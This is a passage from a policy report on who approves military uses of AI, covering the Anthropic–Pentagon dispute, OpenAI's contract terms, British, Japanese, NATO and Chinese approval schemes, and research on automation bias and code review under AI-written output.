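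On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands for now, and Judge Lin's ruling was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

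### What OpenAI's terms add

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified use just as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two are very close to the limits that Anthropic had lost its contract over, but OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule.

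The contract clauses are narrower than the red lines because they apply only where another rule already requires human control or approval. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The system also may not take over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities". Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so the first clause doesn't either.

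A third clause requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to be rigorously tested, and cites the directive as the reason. These clauses may still be useful, because a breach of Pentagon policy would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract. They give the supplier a remedy but don't add any decision that a person must make.

OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, keeps control of its safeguards, and runs and updates classifiers to check that no use crosses the red lines. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the contract excludes. The cloud-only restriction is a good safeguard against putting the model inside a drone that loses its radio link, but a much weaker one against targeting software in a headquarters, which can use a cloud model to rank buildings and send the list to any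 connected weapon.

OpenAI also says its own cleared staff will be "in the loop". It describes engineers who help the government and safety researchers who help improve the systems, but does not say that either group can reject an output before anyone uses it. If they can't, they may review or monitor the system, but their approval is not required.

The surveillance terms changed within days. Language added on 2 March bans intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data the government buys. Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would also need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. The new language seems to add more to existing rules than the weapons clause does, although "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about data a model collects by accident.

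### If the Pentagon changes its policy

The Pentagon is due to rewrite the directive that OpenAI's contract cites. OpenAI says the new version would not loosen the contract's terms, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that OpenAI appears to be wrong.

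The published wording supports the view that the human-control clause would change with law and policy. The testing clause cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the human-control clause refers only to what law or policy "requires". The parties could have dated that clause too if they wanted to freeze the rule. If a new directive dropped the requirement for human judgment for one class of drone, then on OpenAI's reading the old standard would still limit how its model could be used with that drone. On the plainer reading, the clause would no longer cover that drone, and only OpenAI's technical safeguards would remain.

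The D.C. Circuit's ruling also makes OpenAI's safeguards less secure. OpenAI can update its classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system, which gives it more control than Anthropic had over a deployed Claude model. The Pentagon agreed to this arrangement, so it has little reason to object now. But if the Pentagon and OpenAI disagreed about a blocked request, the majority's broad definition of manipulation could cover OpenAI.

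Hegseth's January order covers all AI contracts, so the agreements for Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok presumably also have to allow any lawful use. They could still include safeguards like OpenAI's if the Pentagon accepts them.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for letting the Pentagon, rather than its suppliers, decide how AI is used is democratic. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or a kind of surveillance, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A Pentagon official also told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully, and it would be odd for a supplier to decide when the military answers for the result. Separate limits from each supplier would also be hard to manage in wartime. A headquarters that linked tools from five suppliers might have to follow five definitions of autonomous warfare,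 some of which could rule out a ship's automatic missile defences.

Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that a supplier whose product weapons makers can't use is a risk to the supply chain. The restrictions he described are broader than the two bans that Judge Lin recorded as the remaining dispute. He may have been referring to other versions of the terms, but his argument is much weaker if only those two bans are at issue.

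Anthropic's best argument is that it knows how its model fails. An aircraft maker sets a maximum speed based on tests of the wings, and an air force that disagrees with the limit doesn't usually call it a veto over its operations. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the department's expertise. If a company thinks its product would kill the wrong people in a particular use, it also has a good reason not to sell it for that use, even if the use is legal, and the Pentagon can then buy from another supplier.

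This argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Engineers could test whether Claude distinguishes a missile launcher from a fuel truck, and the two sides could agree in advance on an error rate at which the ban would lapse. But a low error rate would not settle whether the government should compile detailed records of its citizens' movements. Anthropic's position on surveillance was mostly a judgment about civil liberties. Congress is better placed to make that judgment for the whole country, though the company can still decline to take part.

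Accepting both arguments would let the government decide what the military may do and suppliers decide what they will sell. That would justify ending Anthropic's contract, which the Pentagon was free to do, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop every military contractor from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic estimated that this attempt could contribute to losses of several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

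## How other countries and NATO set the level of approval

Britain has published a scale that links the risk of a military AI system to the seniority of the person who must approve it. Japan sorts AI equipment under development into two classes, and only the riskier class needs outside review. NATO and China have endorsed human responsibility or control in general terms, without specifying who must approve what. These arrangements mostly concern whether a force may build or use a tool. When the tool drafts a plan, older rules about command usually determine who approves the plan.

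### Britain's five risk ratings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936, applies to everyone in the ministry who develops, buys or uses AI. A project team must assess the ethical risk at the outset, including possible physical harm, unfair bias and gaps in human responsibility. It considers how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, then gives each use of AI one of five ratings:

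| Rating | Who must approve the use |
|---|---|
| Critical or Severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole department, such as its committee for military requirements or the one for investments |
| Moderate or Minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army or the Royal Air Force, which can delegate the decision |

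The ministry normally sends a project to its top committees because it is expensive or affects a lot of other work. Under JSP 936, an inexpensive tool may have to go to them too. For example, a targeting aid built by a small team at low cost could still need the Second Permanent Under Secretary's approval.

However, the rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all the safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose a planning tool proposes an unlawful target in one plan out of 100, and the team expects a reviewing officer to catch 95% of these mistakes. The residual risk is one bad plan in 2,000, which might earn a Moderate rating. If the officer actually catches only half, the risk is one in 200, ten times what was approved. The US safety standard has much the same weakness when it gives credit for having a person in between. In Britain, an optimistic assumption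 about the reviewer can also mean that a lower-ranking official examines that assumption.

The ministry gives special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, and to novel or contentious uses. Teams must refer these uses to its AI policy unit if the ethical risk is high enough that the department's top leadership should be responsible for it. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, teams must halt its development or use until they can manage the risks.

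All these approvals are for a use of AI, such as drafting courses of action for a brigade. JSP 936 doesn't require anyone, including the Second Permanent Under Secretary, to approve each course of action. Its closest rule is that a relevant expert "should" make additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" only recommended practice, so a team with a good reason could skip these checks. The rule provides for the expert to review the output but doesn't give them the power to refuse it.

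### Who applies the British scale

Each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that it has suitable rules, training and ways to escalate problems. These officers don't test or certify AI systems, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Most risks stay with the people running each project, at "the lowest appropriate level". Very senior officials or ministers "may be required" to consider or sign off uses that are novel, contentious or higher-risk. This is looser than the 2024 table, in which a Severe rating automatically goes to the highest level.

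Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer by October 2025, including the Royal Navy and a state-owned steel forge in Sheffield. The biggest problem they shared was a shortage of qualified people. A team without an AI specialist may not realise how its tool can fail, and so may rate the tool's risk too low.

The method for assigning the ratings is mostly not public. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit with two stages. Teams first answer a few questions about benefits, risks and safeguards. If the risk is medium or higher, they should then consult experts and others with a stake in the project, and high or very high risks need more senior approval. These labels differ from the five in JSP 936, although the designers intended the toolkit to match its levels. *Supporting Resources*, an undated web page from a project with the government's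 defence laboratory, describes the full toolkit as unavailable to the general public. Outsiders can therefore see that a use rated Severe needs a very senior approver, but not what would give a planning tool that rating.

The ministry is still issuing more detailed instructions. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, its Defence AI Centre published a handbook in 2026 that explains how teams should gather evidence and when they should escalate a decision. The handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when he wrote. The ministry has also promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version should be due about now.

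### British office tools and coding assistants

JSP 936 clearly covers decision-support tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics, as well as language models for personnel work. It excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Using Copilot to tidy the minutes of a meeting is therefore excluded, but using it to draft a strike plan is probably covered.

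She may not notice that she has crossed that line, because she is still using the same program. No project team has assessed the strike plan as a new use of AI, so nobody has assigned it a rating or an approver. GenAI.mil creates a similar problem in the United States.

Users of the office tools that JSP 936 excludes remain responsible for checking the output. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that a freedom of information request confirmed in November that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information and keeps no central record of which policy documents contain it. JSP 936 does require people to label documents and images they made with AI, which would at least warn later readers, but it is unclear whether this rule covers the excluded tools.

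JSP 936 covers a wide range of AI software but doesn't mention coding assistants. If a supplier uses one to build an AI targeting system, JSP 936 covers the system, and the supplier must explain why its third-party tools haven't made the system less trustworthy. An ordinary stock-control program written with the same assistant contains no AI, and the assistant might count as an office tool if a mistake in the code would do little harm. It wouldn't count as one if the code steers an aircraft, and Britain's separate standard for safety-related software would apply anyway. The American Instruction 8430.01 is easier to follow here because it deals directly with AI-written code.

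### Targeting and foreign AI in Britain

The British scale will probably matter most for Asgard, an army programme to find and strike targets faster. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that in January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will work for four years on software for the "decide" step, between detecting a target and attacking it. The ministry says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". Both that phrase and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" can mean approving each target or only setting limits beforehand.

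Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". A British commander would still have to answer for a strike on the wrong building. Dropping the requirement would not by itself change the five ratings. Even if nobody had to approve a weapon's targets, a minister might still have to approve the weapon.

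Britain is also importing more AI and data. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes an August agreement that lets Britain train its systems on Ukrainian battlefield data and a September partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The article calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Under JSP 936, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, acting through local staff, must be satisfied that foreign AI and data meet British policy. This is hard to check if the foreign supplier won't reveal how it trained the model.

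### Japan's two classes

Japan's Ministry of Defense took a simpler approach in its June 2025 *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, which sorts AI equipment by whether the AI's output affects a function that can destroy something. If it does, the project must pass a legal and policy review before it starts. All other AI equipment is classed as low-risk.

The reviewers, who include legal experts, ask whether the planned weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and allow precautions before an attack. They also check that it isn't a lethal weapon operating without human involvement, and that people could exercise an appropriate level of judgment within a responsible chain of command. The ministry cancels the project if the concept fails. Otherwise, the equipment is classed as high-risk and goes on to a technical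 review.

The technical reviewers are ministry staff who specialise in AI, and they can consult outside experts. They review the project before it starts, before design approval, before testing and before operations begin. Their checks include whether the operator can intervene at the right moment, whether the design discourages excessive trust in the AI, and whether the developers tested it in several ways. For a drone that picks out enemy boats, they might find at the design stage that the operator has three seconds to cancel an attack, and tell the engineers to allow more time. Fixing this fault would be much more expensive if the only review came at the end.

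A low-risk project skips both reviews. Its own office checks it against the same technical questions, for example at progress meetings. This seems adequate for an engine-maintenance aid, but less so for a system that routes ambulances, because its errors can kill people even though it destroys nothing. Britain would rate the ambulance system by the harm it might cause, so it could need a much more senior approver there.

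Japan's high-risk projects go to review meetings, and the ministry leaves the detailed procedures and institutional arrangements to separate rules. The Japan Times reports that objectivity is a challenge because ministry officials do the screening themselves. It also reports that the reviews depend on how much companies disclose about AI they regard as intellectual property.

Japan's guideline applies only to research and development, mainly prototypes, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that a headquarters buys ready-made to draft plans. The defence ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025) records Gen Nakatani, the minister at the time, describing research and development as one of the "numerous settings" in which AI is used. A broader 2024 policy mentions command and control, logistics and administration. The Decoder's *Japan's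 defense ministry releases first AI policy to tackle shrinking population* quotes the policy's principle that "AI supports human judgment, and human involvement in its use should be ensured". A person who reviews the AI's output but has no power to reject it could satisfy that principle.

### NATO's principles and its copy of Maven

NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under these principles, uses of AI should be lawful, traceable and reliable, with "clear human responsibility", and people should limit bias and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. The principles don't rank uses by risk or specify who must approve them. A review board of member states has been working on a certification standard for responsible AI, which the British ministry expects will influence later versions of JSP 936. Certification could show that a tool meets agreed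 tests, but a commander would still have to judge the plans it produces.

In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. The staff there use it to combine intelligence, make plans and choose targets. Under NATO's AI principles, a person has to be responsible for how the staff use it, but that person could be the analyst who accepts a suggestion, the officer who briefs it or the commander who signs the plan. NATO may have more specific internal instructions for its staff.

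NATO plans need the same approval whether or not software helped write them. Military commanders send a major operation plan to the North Atlantic Council, where each member has a veto. The Council approves the broad plan and its limits, so it would never see most of what the Maven software suggested or left out.

Each NATO member keeps ultimate command of its own forces and decides how to rate and approve its own AI. Britain says its ethical principles are closely aligned with NATO's, but the five ratings are British, and another ally could let a major approve a use of AI that Britain would refer to a minister. A British officer who uses NATO's Maven is using foreign AI, so JSP 936 suggests that someone in Britain should have checked it against British policy. It is less clear how that works inside a shared headquarters, where officers from other countries may be using the same system.

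### China's official position

China has told the United Nations that weapons using AI should remain under human control. In 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. One feature of these weapons would be that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon that people could switch off might therefore escape the ban, in which case monitoring it would be enough, even if nobody approved its targets.

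These positions concern weapons, and the evidence about planning software is thin. In 2024 Reuters described a paper in which researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, adapted an older Llama model from Meta to answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reported a university team's claim that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same.

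Tenders show what units want to buy, and university papers describe what researchers say they built. Neither shows whether a Chinese headquarters uses a language model to plan real operations, or who must approve the result. The units with the most advanced tools also have the most reason to keep them out of public tenders.

In China's armed forces, Party committees make major decisions collectively, and a unit's commander and political commissar share responsibility. This suggests that a committee might approve an important AI-drafted plan, at least when there is time for it to meet. That could bring more people into the decision, or it could make it harder to tell which of them was supposed to check the plan.

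### International texts

No international text yet sets a binding level of approval for military AI. The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 covers decision-support tools as well as weapons, and 58 states had endorsed it by December 2024, according to Japan's guideline. Those states agreed that senior officials should oversee "high-consequence" uses and that people who approve the use of AI should have enough training to resist automation bias. These are political commitments, as are the documents from the military AI summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that UN experts adopted in 2019 aren't binding either, although the existing law of war is. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, which relays a UK Defence Journal report, says that Britain has joined a consensus to prepare a new instrument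 on how the law of war applies to lethal autonomous weapons. States haven't yet chosen its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. A protocol about weapons might well not cover a model that only drafts plans.

### One air plan under each scheme

Suppose an air headquarters uses a language model to draft tomorrow's air-tasking plan, which assigns aircraft, weapons, targets and refuelling to every mission. The draft contains 200 flights, including 30 strikes. One strike is on a warehouse that a three-year-old report describes as an ammunition store, but an aid agency now keeps food there.

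| | Who approves the tool | Who approves tomorrow's plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An official accepts the security risk; the senior review for autonomous weapons probably doesn't apply | The air commander or a delegate, under command rules |
| Britain | Anyone from a delegated official in the Royal Air Force to a minister, depending on the rating | JSP 936 doesn't specify; command rules apply |
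| Japan | Review meetings if the ministry develops the tool and its output affects weapons; otherwise its project office, or unspecified if the tool is bought ready-made | The guideline doesn't specify; command rules apply |
| NATO | The 2021 principles don't specify | The air commander, although each ally can withhold its own aircraft |
| China | Public positions don't specify | Public positions don't specify; perhaps the commander and the Party committee |
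| Political Declaration | Senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses; no approver specified | Not specified |

In Britain, two competent teams could assess this tool, with the same officer using it, and seek approval from people at very different levels. One team might assume that the officer will check every strike properly, rate the residual risk as Moderate and get approval within the Royal Air Force. The other might notice that she has an hour for 30 strikes, or two minutes each, and decide that she can't be counted on to find a three-year-old date. If that team rates the risk as Severe, the decision goes to the Second Permanent Under Secretary.

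In Japan, the reviews required could depend on whether the tool is connected to the aircraft. If it sends target coordinates straight to the aircraft, its output clearly affects a destructive function and the project needs both reviews. If planners print the draft and type the coordinates in by hand, the developer could argue that people, not the AI, control the weapons. The risk to the food warehouse is the same in both cases, as long as the planners copy the coordinates correctly.

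Unlike the other arrangements, NATO air operations include a national representative who can refuse a mission for that country's aircraft, which allies call playing the "red card". The representative has real power of approval and no stake in defending the headquarters' plan, but that power covers only one country's aircraft. If the Danish representative notices the old date and refuses, the commander could still assign the warehouse to another ally's crew, unless somebody tells him why she refused.

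## How well human reviewers catch errors

To stop a mistaken strike on a food warehouse, an officer with two minutes to review each strike in a draft air plan needs time to ask where the target came from. She also needs information from outside the tool, such as the original report with its date or a recent photograph. She must have enough skill to recognise that a three-year-old report is weak evidence of what a warehouse holds today, and the authority to take the strike off the list. Time and skill don't make up for missing information, because even an expert can't see how old the report is if her screen shows only coordinates.

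Automation bias can weaken all four. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. A reviewer who is short of time may rely on the recommendation instead of searching for herself. Once she has read "ammunition store", she may take the pallets in a blurred photograph for ammunition, which makes the photograph less useful as independent information. If she doubts her skill, deferring to the tool seems sensible, but the more often she defers, the less practice she gets. She still has the formal authority to refuse, but accepting takes one click, while refusing means explaining herself and delaying the plan.

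A more accurate tool can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-relying on an aid when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a tool makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and the reviewer catches 8, so 2 get through. If a better tool makes only 2 errors, but the reviewer has stopped looking and catches neither, 2 still get through.

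Academics argue in a submission to the United Nations, published by the Asser Institute, a legal research centre in The Hague, that people often treat errors in decision-support tools as non-critical because they assume human oversight will compensate. The academics think this oversight is often superficial. Britain's risk ratings and the US software safety matrix both treat a system as less risky when a person stands between its output and the resulting action, so their accuracy depends on how many errors that person catches.

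### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each.

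After most answers, a supposed team member offered a recommendation, and the participant could change or keep the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, and the results fit. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People also switched answers more often when the pictures were harder.

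Switching wasn't always a mistake, though, because the advice was right about half the time, and someone who switched to a correct answer had used the tool well. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the study is better evidence of how far AI sways people without the relevant skill than of how a trained analyst would behave.

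Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. They describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Cadets are training to be officers but haven't yet done this work professionally. The comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

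In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets did much better than the public: when the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences in practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The study also reports lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but those include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

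Even the 8% figure probably slightly understates how often wrong advice led cadets to abandon a correct answer, because it appears to include rounds in which a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI. Cadets got about 77% of the practice pictures right. If they did about as well on their own in the rounds with wrong advice, that advice overturned roughly one correct answer in ten.

Training may explain the difference between the two groups, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove it. They ran the public survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also volunteers who received a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

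Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and it would usually be sensible outside the experiment, where testing tends to make a tool more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets who trusted the adviser more because of it were more vulnerable to its bad advice, and officers could have the same problem with an approved targeting tool that fails in a case its testers never tried.

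The cadets in the aircraft task also had several advantages that reviewers in a headquarters often lack. They answered before they saw the advice, had the picture and a guide to the features in front of them, and could keep their own answer without justifying it to a superior. An analyst who opens a satellite image on which software has already drawn a yellow box has none of these advantages unless someone provides them. I expect such an analyst to follow bad advice more often than the cadets did, though the experiment can't show how much more often.

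The design could not test errors of omission at all, because the people who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

People can also reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and members of the public in 45%, which they call algorithm aversion. Those figures appear to include everyone who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer, so they don't measure how often people distrusted the AI.

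People have died both when operators rejected correct automated output and when they relied on faulty output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews customarily favoured the automated settings.

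Professional experience helps, but evidence from medicine suggests it doesn't remove the problem. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside what they believed was an AI's suggestion. The most experienced readers graded about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. These results aren't directly comparable with the cadets', because grading a mammogram involves finer distinctions than naming the owner of an aircraft, but the radiologists were qualified and doing their normal work.

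There is much less evidence on serving officers and analysts. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how to use it. Those attitudes may not predict how people act under time pressure. The Air Force's DASH experiments did use serving battle managers, but the published results mostly compare the quality of human and machine options and don't include how many bad options the people rejected. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers.

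### Code review when output doubles

Software teams record every change and who approved it, so researchers can follow reviewers through years of real work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized civilian company that sells software to other businesses. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

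| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times as many) |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
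| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total volume of changes rose 3.1 times, partly because its workforce grew. The number of people who reviewed changes rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each of them doubled. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month both before and after, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the number of such changes rose about nine times.

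The company's quality measures changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six percentage points. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

A revert happens when someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The flat revert rate makes it unlikely that the new code was causing many sudden, obvious failures, but it does not show that reviewers caught as many errors as before. Code that leaks data slowly, or miscalculates only in rare conditions, can stay in use for months without anyone reverting it. The targeting screen's wrong clock would be an example.

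Growth in pull requests can also hide problems. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, but they fell as a share of all pull requests because the total rose faster. He and his colleagues conclude only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and say they can't rule out other harms. The merge rate is even less informative, since a company can keep it steady by making approval easier.

Reviewers did check AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. This suggests that the total review load did more harm than any special trust in AI. Late in the period, the company reduced the load partly by approving some changes automatically.

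Evidence from public code projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than human changes, but changes from all five merged faster on average. The agents may have received smaller and simpler tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI help closed without any explicit review. On these changes, contributors who didn't own the code faced less scrutiny than core members, the reverse of the pattern for purely human work.

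*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a small number of very active people may account for most of it. Among "fleet operators", who seem to be developers running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. In projects that stayed active throughout, the review rate was about 40%, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

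None of these projects is military. Pentagon teams must review AI-written code as rigorously as hand-written code, but that requirement doesn't provide more reviewers.

### What a lighter review could miss

Suppose, hypothetically, that a small team makes 40 changes a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each, or 20 hours in all. If the number of changes grew by a factor of 2.09, the figure from He and colleagues, the team would have about 84 to review. In the same 20 hours, it could spend about 14 minutes on each.

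Suppose also that 5% of changes contain a serious error, which is 2 errors a week at first. If the reviewers catch 80% of them, they miss 0.4 a week. After the increase, there are about 4.2 errors a week. If the hurried reviewers catch only 60%, they miss about 1.7 a week, roughly four times as many as before. To keep missed errors at 0.4 a week, they would have to catch about 90% of the errors with less than half the time for each change.

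This might barely change the revert rate. The share of all changes with a missed error would have risen from 1% to 2%. If the team eventually reverted a quarter of those changes, its revert rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary reverts.

The real error rate depends on the model, the task and what counts as an error. In 2025 Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, gave more than 100 language models 80 coding tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of the results. It chose tasks that a programmer could complete either safely or unsafely, so the figure doesn't apply to all AI-written code. The models are now more than a year old, and Veracode tested their code before any human review.

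The result is still a good reason to scan everything. Many of the flaws were well-known kinds, such as letting text from a web form run as code in a page, and scanners are fairly good at finding some of these. Reviewers with 14 minutes could then spend them on errors scanners can't recognise, such as the supply dashboard averaging a squadron's filter use over the wrong period.

### Does an approval button prove control?

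On 16 September 2026, the House's human rights commission held a hearing on military AI. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that she wanted the person to have time, information and the ability to challenge the system. Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, raised the questions of how the systems fail, how to audit them and how to train their users.

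The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, but none from the Pentagon or an AI company. The commission has members from both parties but can't pass legislation.

Mysyshyn's argument fits the evidence from software. At He and colleagues' company, about half of all changes had a human approval without a comment, and no one can tell from the records which of those approvals followed a careful reading. Approval can still work. Most cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received, even though they had ten seconds or less to study each aircraft, because they had some skill and could check the picture themselves.

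Defenders of AI tools can reply that staff make mistakes without them. The cadets got about 23% of their practice pictures wrong before they had any adviser. The Vincennes crew would have done better to believe their combat system, and the Ranger platoon leader who fired on his own men was not using AI. It may be right to use a tool if a staff with it makes fewer errors in its finished plans than a similar staff without it, even though reviewers miss some of the tool's mistakes.

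Another reply is that AI can free people's time for judgment. Cameron Stanley's claim that Maven spares people manual work gives this some support. Kahn and colleagues cite a stronger example from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000.

The benefit depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose a tool cuts the work on one target from 60 minutes to 10. A headquarters could spend 20 of the 50 minutes saved on checking the target again and still finish twice as fast. If it instead processed six times as many targets, or sent most of the staff elsewhere, nobody would have more time to think. At He and colleagues' company, the time went mostly into writing more code. Gary Corn, the former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the military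 is now sprinting "as fast as we can with scissors".

### Four remedies

A reviewer who doesn't see the recommendation at first has to form her own opinion. The officer would look at the photographs and source reports for the warehouse and record whether she thinks it is a valid target before seeing what the tool proposed. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs of this sort, including one in which people made their own decision first, reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explaining the advice did. People liked the most effective designs least. In the aircraft experiments, participants made their own decision first in every round, so the results can't show how much doing so helped.

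Explanations are a less reliable alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs push people to verify the output independently.

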